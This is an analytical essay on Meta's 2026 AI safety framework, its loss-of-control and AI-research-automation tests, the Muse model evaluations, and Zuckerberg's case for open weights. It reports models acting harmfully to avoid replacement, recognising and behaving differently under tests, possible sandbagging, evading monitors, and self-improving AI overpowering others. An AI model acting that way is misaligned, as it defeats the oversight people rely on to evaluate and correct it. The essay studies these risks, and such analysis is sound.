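Zuckerberg was right that Meta had never open-sourced everything. In 2023, for example, it withheld Voicebox, a speech-generation model, because of the risk of misuse. But developers cared mainly about Llama, and Meta had released the weights of its leading Llama models in each generation up to Llama 3. Commentators who expected this to change were therefore right to take the sentence seriously. "Bye bye" proved too final, though, because Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

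By the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg had described his safety exception three times in two years without saying what would trigger it. He had now also given a commercial reason for keeping models closed, so if Meta withheld one, outsiders could not tell from his statements which reason was behind the decision.

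## How the 2026 revision brought AI research automation in

On 8 April 2026, eight months after Zuckerberg's letter, Meta replaced the 2025 framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April. Meta still worked backwards from catastrophic outcomes to threat scenarios, but it added loss of control as a third area of risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta now thinks AI research automation is one way control could fail, so it has a test for it and a rule for models that pass. Meta also rewrote its risk thresholds, removing the instruction to stop development.

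### Loss of control as a risk

Meta's list of outcomes for hacking and weapons covers attacks and the spread of the means to carry them out. The outcomes it lists for loss of control are failures of the measures that let people direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta named two such failures, in which a company could lose the ability to evaluate its models' safety before deploying them or to monitor them in operation.

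Meta thought nobody could foresee many of the disasters that might follow, so it did not try to list them. Its research suggested that many paths to disaster involve the same few failures. Focusing on those failures is sensible, because testers can check whether a particular safeguard still works. They can't rehearse a gradual loss of control across a whole company, which would have been a problem under the 2025 framework.

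The new outcomes fit Meta's four criteria less well. Meta kept the rule that an outcome must be catastrophic and either immediate or impossible to remedy, but a company that can't test its models fast enough has not yet caused a catastrophe and can still slow down. Meta addressed this in a footnote by assuming, as it could have done in 2025, that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended.

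Meta also dropped its remark about not spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks". It wrote instead that its approach allowed for "systematic evaluation of emergent, less substantiated risks", and listed dangers it was studying but could not yet test for properly, including nuclear and radiological weapons, AI control of drones and other machinery, people gradually giving up oversight of AI, and models that copy themselves out of a company's control. OpenAI had kept a similar list since 2025.

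### When development outruns evaluation

In the first of Meta's loss-of-control scenarios, AI development speeds up until new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta calls the ability that would enable this "Autonomous AI R&D" and describes it as consistently completing, without help, tasks representative of an AI researcher's work. The other scenarios concern models that behave differently when tested or evade the systems that monitor them.

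Suppose a company needs six weeks to test a model properly, and its researchers produce a significantly more capable one every twelve weeks. The testers finish well before the next model arrives. If AI then does much of the research and a new model arrives every four weeks, the company will build six models in 24 weeks but have time to test only four, assuming it tests them one at a time. It can hire more testers, run tests in parallel, build more slowly or cut the tests short. Cutting them short is tempting when rivals are moving at the same speed.

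Whether this happens depends on how fast models are developed and how fast they are evaluated. Meta's test for the scenario covers only the speed of development. The company set no limit on how long its evaluations may take or how many untested models it may accumulate, though both would be easier to measure than a model's ability to do research.

### The two-stage test

Meta begins with a "capability checkpoint", a fairly easy test of whether a model has the minimum ability the scenario requires. For AI research, Meta gives the example of a model that can "autonomously and consistently" complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional familiar with such work at least two hours. Meta rates a model that fails every checkpoint "moderate or lower" for loss of control. A model that passes any checkpoint goes on to an enhanced evaluation with harder, more realistic tasks.

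In the enhanced evaluation, Meta checks whether the model can, without help, do the research that Meta's senior research engineers do to make AI more capable, whether it makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or both. If Meta concludes that the model would substantially contribute to the scenario, it does more threat modelling and prepares safety cases to decide whether the risk is high or critical.

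The two-hour checkpoint was already low when Meta published it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours in August 2025, and METR's November 2026 update put the best public models at up to 27 hours. These are the lengths of task that a model completes half the time, whereas Meta wants consistent success, so the comparison needs an adjustment. On METR's curve, with its slope β set to 1 for simplicity, the chance of completing a two-hour task is

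1 / (1 + 2/2.28) ≈ 53% for GPT-5, and 1 / (1 + 2/27) ≈ 93% for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

GPT-5 would probably not count as consistent, but the leading models of late 2026 almost certainly would, at least on tasks with answers that a computer can check. A checkpoint can have a low threshold because it is meant to identify which models need closer study. Anthropic used software tasks of two to eight hours this way in 2025. But now that the strongest models pass the checkpoint easily, the assessment depends almost entirely on the enhanced evaluation.

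A senior research engineer is a good standard in one respect, because Meta employs such people and can test a model on their real work, which no rival could have trained on. But nobody outside Meta can check the result, and Meta did not say how many tasks it would use, how often the model must succeed, or how much human help would disqualify it. The standard is also higher than Anthropic's lower threshold in 2025, the work of an entry-level researcher. Thousands of copies of a competent junior researcher might speed up development a good deal even if none matched a senior engineer. Meta would then have to rely on its other criterion, the speed of AI progress.

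The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta's assessment of the model it launched alongside the framework, first set numerical thresholds for the checkpoint. One was solving more than half of the problems in a hard subset of SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software. In July 2026 a later model narrowly exceeded that threshold. Meta then ran the enhanced evaluation, as intended, before rating the model's loss-of-control risk moderate or lower, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta added that such numbers inform its assessment but do not determine it.

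### Good behaviour is not enough

Meta tests what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. It gave two example limits for models that pass certain checkpoints: a score of at least 40% on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which tests how readily a model working as an agent will do something harmful to reach its goal or avoid being replaced.

These limits are very lenient. The honesty limit is even looser than the one xAI set in 2025. The other limit would allow a model that misbehaves in nearly half of trials, as the first Muse Spark did (47.7%). Meta described the limits as illustrative and open to revision.

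An honest, obedient model can speed up AI research as much as a deceptive one, and perhaps more, because staff would trust it with more of the work. Good scores for behaviour are therefore no reason to lower the rating of a model that can automate research. Meta came close to this mistake in July, when it summarised its finding on loss of control by saying that Muse Spark 1.1 lacked the necessary "combination of capabilities and propensities". However, its detailed assessment of AI research relied on the model's capabilities.

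### The footnote on faster progress

Meta explained in a footnote how it would recognise that AI progress was substantially faster than before. The model must saturate benchmarks within six months of their publication, meaning that it scores so well that they no longer distinguish it from better models. It must do this in several important domains, such as mathematical reasoning, scientific knowledge, reasoning about images and agentic tasks. In each domain, it must do this on at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period.

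ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, shows how demanding this is. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That improvement took about eight months, two months too long to qualify.

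Astra's perfect score depended on software adapted for OpenAI's models, and it scored 70.3% on the standard version. Meta did not define saturation, so it is unclear which of these results the company would use.

The larger problem is that how long a benchmark lasts depends on how hard its designers made it. Designers respond to better models by writing harder problems, so that their tests stay useful. Progress could double in speed while each new benchmark still lasted eight months, and models may master an easy benchmark within weeks even in a year of ordinary progress. Outsiders can check the six-month limit, but it is a poor measure of acceleration.

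Astra's score would not count under Meta's test in any case, because the test concerns Meta's own model. This makes sense for deciding what to do with that model, since a rival's success does not make it more dangerous. But if Meta is some months behind, its models may appear too late to saturate any benchmark within six months of its publication, even while they are speeding up Meta's research.

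The test could also give a false positive. A model that has done no research itself may do well on new benchmarks because Meta spent more on computing. To find out whether AI caused the acceleration, Meta would have to study its own development work, as METR studied Anthropic's in October 2026. Meta did promise to establish ways to track how autonomous research affects the rate of AI progress. This tracking would be more useful than the footnote and would probably give an earlier warning, since a pattern that needs two benchmarks in every domain may take more than a year to appear.

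### What changes for an open release

The earlier example was a model that can do a research engineer's job for days at a time but gives attackers little help with weapons or hacking. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have rated it moderate and published the weights. Under the 2026 revision, the model would pass the two-hour checkpoint, and if it could also do the work of a senior engineer, Meta would probably have to rate it high or critical. Meta could then deploy it only after safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

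Meta would probably struggle to apply its safeguards for loss of control to an open model. It lists better detection of dangerous behaviour, safety cases, research on keeping models easy to monitor, and tracking of AI's effect on progress. Nearly all of these depend on watching the model, which Meta can't do on other people's computers. Meta also committed to testing an open model's safeguards against people who can retrain it. The most important change from 2025 is that Meta, if it applied these rules strictly, could not publish a model that had reached the high threshold for AI research.

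Meta could still get around this limit. In its scenario, capabilities outpace "the organization's evaluation processes", which most naturally means Meta's own. Meta might hire enough testers to keep up with its own models, conclude that the risk had fallen, and publish the weights, even though a company that downloaded them might have no testers.

Meta also wrote that loss of control may occur "with similar probability" under any type of deployment, including internal use. This is reasonable for a model that evades monitoring but less convincing for AI research automation, because open release gives many more developers the ability to automate AI research, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

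The 2026 revision dropped a sentence in the 2025 framework telling testers to allow for abilities, such as automated AI R&D, that a model might use to improve its own dangerous skills. Instead, Meta promised that before it releases a model's weights, or offers a service through which customers can fine-tune it, testers will train the model further in the relevant dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. This is a better safeguard, and it addresses the omission that weakened Meta's tests of Code World Model. The estimate will still be too low if outsiders later train the model more skilfully than Meta did.

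### The rewritten thresholds

Meta appended a change log to the new framework. Its main entries concern the thresholds:

| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy (now "moderate or lower") |
| Main standard | The model uniquely enables a threat scenario | The model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |

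The new wording for high-risk models is a smaller retreat than it appears. In 2025, Meta already planned to reduce the risk of such models to moderate, and could then release them. Meta now rates a model before applying safeguards and keeps that rating on record, so a model can be rated high-risk and still be on sale if Meta judges the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

The change at the critical threshold matters more. Under the 2025 version, Meta would pause development while it looked for a solution. Meta now says it will continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and has safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Development should therefore still stop without those safeguards. But the new text drops the word "pause", and its table of thresholds requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define. These changes would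 make it easier for an executive to justify continuing to train a model.

In the 2026 revision, Meta also removed its option to move a model from critical to high by adding a new threat scenario to the framework.

The new main standard is stricter. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, whereas a uniquely enabling model had to be the essential controlling factor. The new standard therefore covers models that help with part of an attack. It also covers a dangerous model when another model is equally dangerous, a case the old standard could miss. Meta did not say how large a contribution must be to count as material.

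The revision keeps the old phrase "uniquely enable" in part of the definition. A model is critical if its continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if its deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. But Meta deleted the part that said the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, the definition no longer excludes a model just because another model is equally dangerous.

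The part of that rule that covers development is new. It suits AI research automation better than anything in the 2025 framework, because a company can lose control of its research before it releases a model. However, Meta defines development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating models. It classes use by its own staff as internal deployment and notes that not every requirement applies to every kind of deployment. It is therefore unclear whether Meta must install safeguards before its engineers use a high-risk model to work on the next one.

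The 2026 revision made other parts of the framework more exact. Meta now treats a model as provisionally high-risk if it solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. Meta will not deploy such a model until it has gone through harder tests. In 2025, Meta had held that no fixed set of numbers could determine whether a model was high-risk.

### Two baselines

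Meta made another useful change that it left out of the log. To get onto the list, an outcome must be "net new". In 2025, that meant nobody could bring it about with existing tools and resources. Meta now considers only what people could do with those tools and resources "without access to general-purpose AI", so an outcome no longer drops off the list once an AI model makes it possible.

Meta did not make the same correction to its definition of uplift studies, which still allows the control group to use existing AI models. Suppose 5% of novices complete a dangerous task with textbooks and the internet, 50% with the AI models already available, and 55% with Meta's new model. The new model raises the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but by 5 points in an uplift study whose control group uses existing models.

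Meta may decide that a model that takes novices from 5% to 55% is a material factor, regardless of what else they could have used. The revised cyber scenarios support that reading, since all three now compare an attack's cost and speed with what would be feasible without frontier AI. But the definition of uplift studies supports the opposite reading, and a reviewer who wanted a lower rating could rely on it.

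This problem hardly affects AI research automation. Two hours of professional work and the job of a senior engineer are fixed standards, so a Meta model that meets them isn't exempt just because a rival's model met them first.

### Which models count, and who decides

The 2025 appendix covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company in Meta's position could argue that its latest model was exempt. Meta now treats a model as frontier AI if it is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or than the most advanced models anywhere, in any of the three areas of risk. A model also counts if it is likely to match one that Meta has already found dangerous, or if Meta used at least 10^26 operations to train it.

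For comparison, a common estimate of training computation is six operations for each weight and each token, or fragment of text. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The limit is therefore about 2.6 times the computation used to train Meta's largest model of 2024. It would be a weak test by itself because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. The comparison with Meta's own earlier models should cover most of what the computing limit misses.

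Under the revision, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating and decide whether to approve a model or ask for more tests or safeguards. The 2025 framework mentioned only a leadership team. Naming specific officers makes it easier to hold someone to account, but the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the laboratory that builds the models, and the Director works under his supervision. Meta is also developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation, though all such reports would reach Wang and the Director as well as Meta's internal governance staff.

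For every frontier release, open or closed, Meta must publish a preparedness report with its test results, rating and reasons. It must update the report when circumstances materially change its assessment, for example if it publishes the weights of a previously closed model. If this rule had applied in 2025, Meta would have had to publish its rating of Llama 4.

Meta discloses less to the public about its internal use of models. It will regularly assess whether its own use of frontier models could lead to a catastrophe, and "as appropriate" send the relevant authorities a summary. It also promised expedited updates if it saw an unprecedentedly rapid increase in relevant capabilities. Of the measures in the framework, these reports are the most likely way for a government to learn that AI research has sped up inside Meta. However, Meta decides when they are appropriate, and the public may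 never see them.

### The legal background

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the framework, Meta explained that more advanced models need more advanced protections and that it was now evaluating how models perform with greater autonomy. It cited no law as a reason for the revision, but many of the changes look like preparations for legal duties.

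California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Meta's compute threshold is almost identical, and its rules on internal use and whistleblowers follow the law closely.

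SB 53 does not explain why Meta added a test for AI research automation. The law counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, which may have encouraged Meta to add loss of control to its framework, but it does not require any threshold for faster research. It also did not require Meta to replace "stop" with "develop with mitigations", though it may have given Meta a motive to do so. A developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework, and an absolute promise is easier to break than a conditional one. The fine of up to $1 million per violation is tiny for Meta, but a public finding that it had broken its safety rules would be embarrassing.

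European law comes closer to covering AI research automation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. The code requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, and lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as one possible source of that risk. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

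Nine months later, Meta's framework resembled the code in several places. Both describe loss of control in terms of people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Both call for a review every twelve months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think the framework or the company's adherence to it is no longer adequate. Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from the Act, under which the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. A company outside the code has to show by some other means that it complies, and a framework that addresses the same subjects would help.

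California's law probably shaped the new reporting duties, and European law probably influenced the decision to include loss of control. Neither law required the senior-engineer standard or the six-month footnote. Meta also had reasons to act without any law, since competitors had covered AI research automation for more than a year and Meta was building research agents of its own.

Meta could have removed some of the doubt by explaining its changes. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and Meta promised that its change log would include a justification for every modification. The log lists the changes but rarely includes the reasons for them. In its announcement, Meta calls the new version "more rigorous" and does not mention that the old one contained an order to stop.

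### Reception and later changes

The framework came out on the same day as Muse Spark, and the model got most of the attention. Fortune's report on the launch, for instance, mentioned the updated framework only in passing.

In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta's framework a better grade than before, but listed the company among those that had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Both judgements are fair, because Meta had added a danger to those the framework covers, named its decision-makers and committed to publishing results, while making its promise to halt development more conditional. The criticism would be too strong only if it meant that Meta no longer had any duty to halt.

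The revision also removed the 2025 framework's statement that Meta intended to keep releasing models openly, and the change log does not record the removal. The 2026 text still praises the transparency that comes with shared weights.

Meta was still using version 2 in July 2026, when it assessed Muse Spark 1.1, and it has promised to review the framework at least once a year. The next substantial change was made outside the framework. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reported that in August Meta announced an independent board governance structure for model releases, along with its return to open weights. The April framework had left release decisions to Wang and his staff, so a board with real authority over them would correct its most obvious weakness.

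## How Meta tested and released the Muse models

Meta launched Muse Spark, its first leading model without open weights, on 8 April 2026. People could use it in the company's assistant, Meta AI, but could not download it. However, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

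By mid-October, Meta had published the weights of two Muse models and was selling access to newer, stronger ones. The main obstacle to releasing the newer models' weights was the risk of biological weapons. As far as Meta's published ratings show, AI research automation did not prevent the release of any of them.

### How good Muse Spark was at AI research

Meta described its tests in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April. It reasoned that a model would need three things to push AI development ahead of the company's evaluations: enough engineering skill, the ability to carry out long technical tasks with little oversight, and the ability to do research faster and better than people or existing tools. Meta looked for these with four benchmarks:

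- The hard subset of SWE-Bench Verified consists of repairs to real software that would take a professional more than an hour.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well a model works through a computer's command line.
- MLE-bench uses 30 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine learning model. A model earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entrants.
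- AIRS-Bench has 20 research problems from machine learning papers and provides no starting code. A score of 0 matches the worst working solution, and 100 matches the best published human result.

| Test | Meta's threshold | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, hard subset | About 50% | 42.9% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
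| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | None given | 59.0% | 75.1% | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| MLE-bench, contests with a medal | 60% | 15.8% | 18.6% | 52.0% | 40.7% |
| AIRS-Bench, average score | None given | 64.8 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks far ahead on MLE-bench, but Meta's staff read the transcripts and found that it seemed to recall winning solutions to some of the contests. They found the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 is a safer comparison, because Meta reported no such problem with it. Its lead over Muse Spark was 2.8 points, and the standard errors of the two scores were 1.6 and 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore about

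√(1.6² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.0 points

so the two models may be equally good at these contests.

Muse Spark could work on each contest for up to 24 hours but submitted after about four, on average. Meta took this as a sign that the model could not handle long, open-ended work. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model that stops early can sometimes do better with software that makes it keep working. Meta acknowledged that different software or more computing power could change its results. The score is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of what a determined user could achieve.

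On AIRS-Bench, Muse Spark beat the best published human result on 5 of the 20 problems, though on two of them it succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts. Its three rivals also beat the human result on five problems, but they had higher averages because they did better on the rest.

Meta concluded that Muse Spark did not substantially contribute to the danger that AI development would outpace evaluation, and rated its overall loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower". These judgments seem right for spring 2026. The test results broadly support them, and outsiders had a similar impression of the model. *Life After Llama* described it as strong on some health and multimodal benchmarks but weak in coding and agentic work.

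The 60% threshold on MLE-bench is harder to justify. No model in Meta's comparison reached it, not even the two that may have memorized some of the answers. GPT-5.4 had the best Terminal-Bench score of the four models but won less than a third of the medals it needed to reach the MLE-bench threshold. Either all the leading models were far from automating AI research, or Kaggle contests are a poor measure of how close they were. None of the four benchmarks measures whether Muse Spark was speeding up Meta's own research, a effect that could also lead to a high rating under the framework.

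### Behaviour during tests

Muse Spark came much closer to Meta's illustrative limit on Agentic Misalignment, the test of harmful behaviour by agents, scoring 47.7% against a limit of 50%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0%, so a far stricter limit was achievable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%, which would have exceeded Meta's limit. Meta judged Muse Spark's result acceptable but worth monitoring.

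Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model Apollo had previously observed. Meta investigated and found that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, which is known as sandbagging. Meta looked for sandbagging in chemistry and biology and did not find enough evidence of it, but did not run the same check on the AI research benchmarks. Nothing suggests that Muse Spark held back on those, and its tendency to finish early has more ordinary explanations. But a model trying to keep its developer from slowing down would have to hide its research ability, among other things, so the check would be useful there too.

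### The June and July reports

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026) covers a version of the model that has several AI agents work together on a hard problem. Meta did not repeat the AI research tests for this version. It expected that better reasoning would not make the model more capable of acting on its own within a chat interface, and ruled out accelerated AI development for that deployment.

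Assessing the model only through a chat interface is reasonable for public use, because the public could not connect the model to their own tools. It is much less reasonable for use inside Meta, where engineers do not have to use the chat interface and where AI research automation would begin. Meta may have assessed its internal use separately without publishing the result.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, to outside programmers as well as in Meta AI. It crossed the software threshold that the first model had missed, solving 24 of the 42 hard repairs (57%) at least once. Counting a problem as solved after one success makes the threshold easier to reach. It is therefore a cautious trigger for further testing, since the framework's own example of a checkpoint requires consistent success.

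Meta then gave Muse Spark 1.1 longer programming and web research tasks and repeated AIRS-Bench. The model scored 77.0, compared with 83 to 86 for its rivals, and beat expert results on 7 of the 20 problems. In three months, Meta had closed about a third of the distance to the best published human results:

(77.0 − 64.8) / (100 − 64.8) ≈ 35%

The July score has a margin of error of 8 points, so the real improvement could be quite a bit smaller or larger. Meta judged that Muse Spark 1.1 still could not reliably carry out key research tasks over a sustained period, and kept the rating at "moderate or lower".

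The conclusion is plausible, but Meta gave readers less evidence to check it against than it did in April. Its assessment of AI research automation includes no MLE-bench score, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether the model had crossed the company's other numerical threshold. Meta also took Gemini 3.1 Pro's AIRS-Bench score from the April report but reported it as 83 instead of the 78.5 on the April scorecard.

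More importantly, Meta relied on published benchmarks. It did not report testing the model on the real work of its senior research engineers, the standard its framework sets.

The model's rate of harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. In about 79% of trials, however, Muse Spark 1.1 remarked that it might be in a test, and Meta found that it behaved differently in those trials. If every harmful action had come from the other 21%, the rate there would still have been only about 5% (1.1 / 0.21). Most of the improvement is therefore probably real, unless the model often recognises a test without remarking on it.

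### Why biology mattered for openness

Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the first Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons. Its testers could not rule out that the model would materially contribute to an attack, though they had not shown that it would enable one. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect people who kept making them, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. It then judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model in Meta AI.

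Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are included in downloaded weights, and users can remove them. The surrounding system can greatly reduce harmful compliance. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark without that system complied with 68.8% of requests for help with social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or information. Inside Meta AI, it complied with 0.4% or less. Meta measured biology refusals with the system's defences in place, so the 98.0% refusal rate on one test does not show how well the model would refuse as a download.

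One argument for publishing the weights anyway was that someone with bad intentions could already download a model roughly as helpful as Muse Spark. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tasks that represent the hard steps in making a weapon. The best open model scored slightly higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56.3 against 50.0), the same on practical execution (92.0) and lower on chemical threats (53.3 against 66.7).

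Meta could have used this comparison to argue for a moderate rating under the 2025 framework. It instead rated Muse Spark high, which is the best evidence so far that the 2026 standard made a practical difference, at least for biology.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, also gave safety as the reason for keeping the model closed. He gave his first interview about it to the podcast Core Memory on 13 May (*Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, 2026). He told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological risk, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. besthub.dev's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, a summary of an interview, adds cyber capabilities and loss of control to the reasons, and reports that future decisions on open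 release would depend on safety evaluations.

Meta's report supports Wang on biology. It gives less support on the other two areas, because Meta rated both "moderate or lower" without relying on the kind of safeguards it needed for biology. Wang may have been describing early warnings that later tests resolved.

Meta also had a commercial interest in keeping models closed. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights in August. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* reports that customers paid 12.5 times less for the text they sent to the model if they let Meta train on their data. Meta gets that data only when people use the model through its interface. This interest may have contributed to the decision to close the model, but it does not show that the biological concern was insincere.

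### Zuckerberg's case for wide distribution

Meta resumed releasing open-weight models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights distilled from its larger Muse models. Hugging Face (2026), which hosts the download, presented it as a way to run coding tools and personal assistants on one's own computer. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without the restrictions that had kept Llama from qualifying as open source. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

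The same day, Zuckerberg explained his reasons in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In his July 2025 letter, he had promised that Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced. In the new essay, he treats wide distribution as a source of safety and says "the most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

He argues that because people want different things, no single superintelligence could serve everybody's values, so trying to build one benevolent system is a mistake. He thinks safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and companies have AI agents that compete with and check one another. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, he says, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

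Zuckerberg repeats his 2024 argument about misuse, that defenders have more computing power than criminals. He adds that open models help people repair software, and that Hugging Face had recently relied on them during a security incident. For biology, he wants governments to control dangerous materials and speed up approval of new treatments, because he expects physical goods to be easier to regulate than knowledge.

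The argument about concentrated power is strong. If one company automated its research and kept the results to itself, nobody outside could check what it was doing, and good intentions would be poor protection. But a balance of power works better in some fields than others. It works better in law, where two lawyers face each other in the same court, and in software, where a company can send a fix to millions of computers. It works less well against pathogens, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, and defenders need time to make and distribute a vaccine, however clever their AI is.

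Zuckerberg acknowledges that there is little history to show how likely biological attacks are, and proposes that developers adjust their strategy if harmful examples emerge. That could work for a closed model, but the developer of an open model will already have lost control of the copies by then.

His view of alignment is also too optimistic. He defines it as making an agent share its user's goals, and argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers will have solved the problem. People abandon products that obviously work against them, but they are much less likely to notice a model that behaves well only while they are watching. Meta's testers needed special experiments to study how Muse Spark behaved when it recognised a test.

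### Self-improvement and the balance of power

Zuckerberg writes that a laboratory will inevitably fall behind unless it lets an AI system direct a substantial amount of computing power towards improving itself. He also warns that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity, and could then overpower everyone else with only a fraction of the world's computing power.

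Some arithmetic shows how small that fraction could be. If self-improving systems have a share *f* of all computing power and use it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else, their share of effective computing power is

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

With Zuckerberg's figure of *k* = 100, 1% of the hardware gives them slightly more than half of the total, and 10% gives them about 92%.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. But in this example people have 90% of the hardware and only 8% of the effective computing power. The remedy works only if the improvements quickly reach the systems that ordinary people use. Companies could deliver them by updating their products or publishing the improved models.

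The essay's argument therefore supports publishing a model that can automate AI research. Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. Zuckerberg promises only that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon" and does not say which ones.

He also suggests that several laboratories might achieve self-improvement at about the same time and check one another, but admits that nobody can be sure the resulting systems will be benevolent. He wants laboratories to monitor the systems' objectives carefully and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour. He does not explain what they would do if AI progress moved too fast for them to see those signs.

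That is the scenario in Meta's framework, which the essay does not mention. The framework and the essay are compatible if Meta pursues self-improvement with adequate safeguards. But in April Meta had described AI development outpacing evaluation as a route to catastrophe, and four months later its chief executive described a race in which holding back means losing. An employee who wanted to slow down could cite the framework but would find little support in the essay.

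The essay does add one check, which gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg writes that no single person should decide how superintelligence is deployed, but he controls 61% of Meta's shareholder votes, according to Fortune, which gives him great influence over who sits on the board. The directors' new power also covers only releases, not internal use.

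### Replies to the essay

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute rejected the essay's direction. In Fortune (2026), he called Meta's path "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and urged governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development, preferring AI tools that people can control. His reply addresses the weakest part of the essay, which is that Zuckerberg takes the race to self-improvement as given and considers only how to share its results. A pause would avoid the dilemma, but it would need competing companies and countries to cooperate, which Zuckerberg evidently does not expect.

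*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a reply on jeremydaly.com, objects that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between a small elite controlling superintelligence and Meta giving it to everyone. Governments could also regulate dangerous uses, require independent audits, make companies pay for the harm their products cause, and fund public research. The criticism is fair. Governments can require audits whether or not a company publishes its weights, so someone who fears concentrated power does not have to accept open release.

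The reply also compares Meta's offer to "a terminal to the king's computer". Most of the essay is about personal agents that Meta would run for billions of people. Meta could change or withdraw these agents at any time, so users would have access to superintelligence without gaining much power over Meta. Open weights do transfer power, because Meta cannot take them back. The essay moves between these two kinds of distribution, though only open weights fit its argument about checks and balances well.

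Other readers looked at Meta's interests. PPC Land, a publication about online marketing, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay of about 6,500 words and no mention of advertising, the business that pays for Meta's AI. Fortune wrote that Meta's commitment to open weights had become less clear in the year before the announcement, and described a media campaign that emphasised competition with China. Zuckerberg argues in the essay that America needs the best open models because they will make up a large share of global use. He also writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", whereas in 2024 he played down the advantage a company gives up by releasing an open model.

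### Muse Spark Open and the newer models

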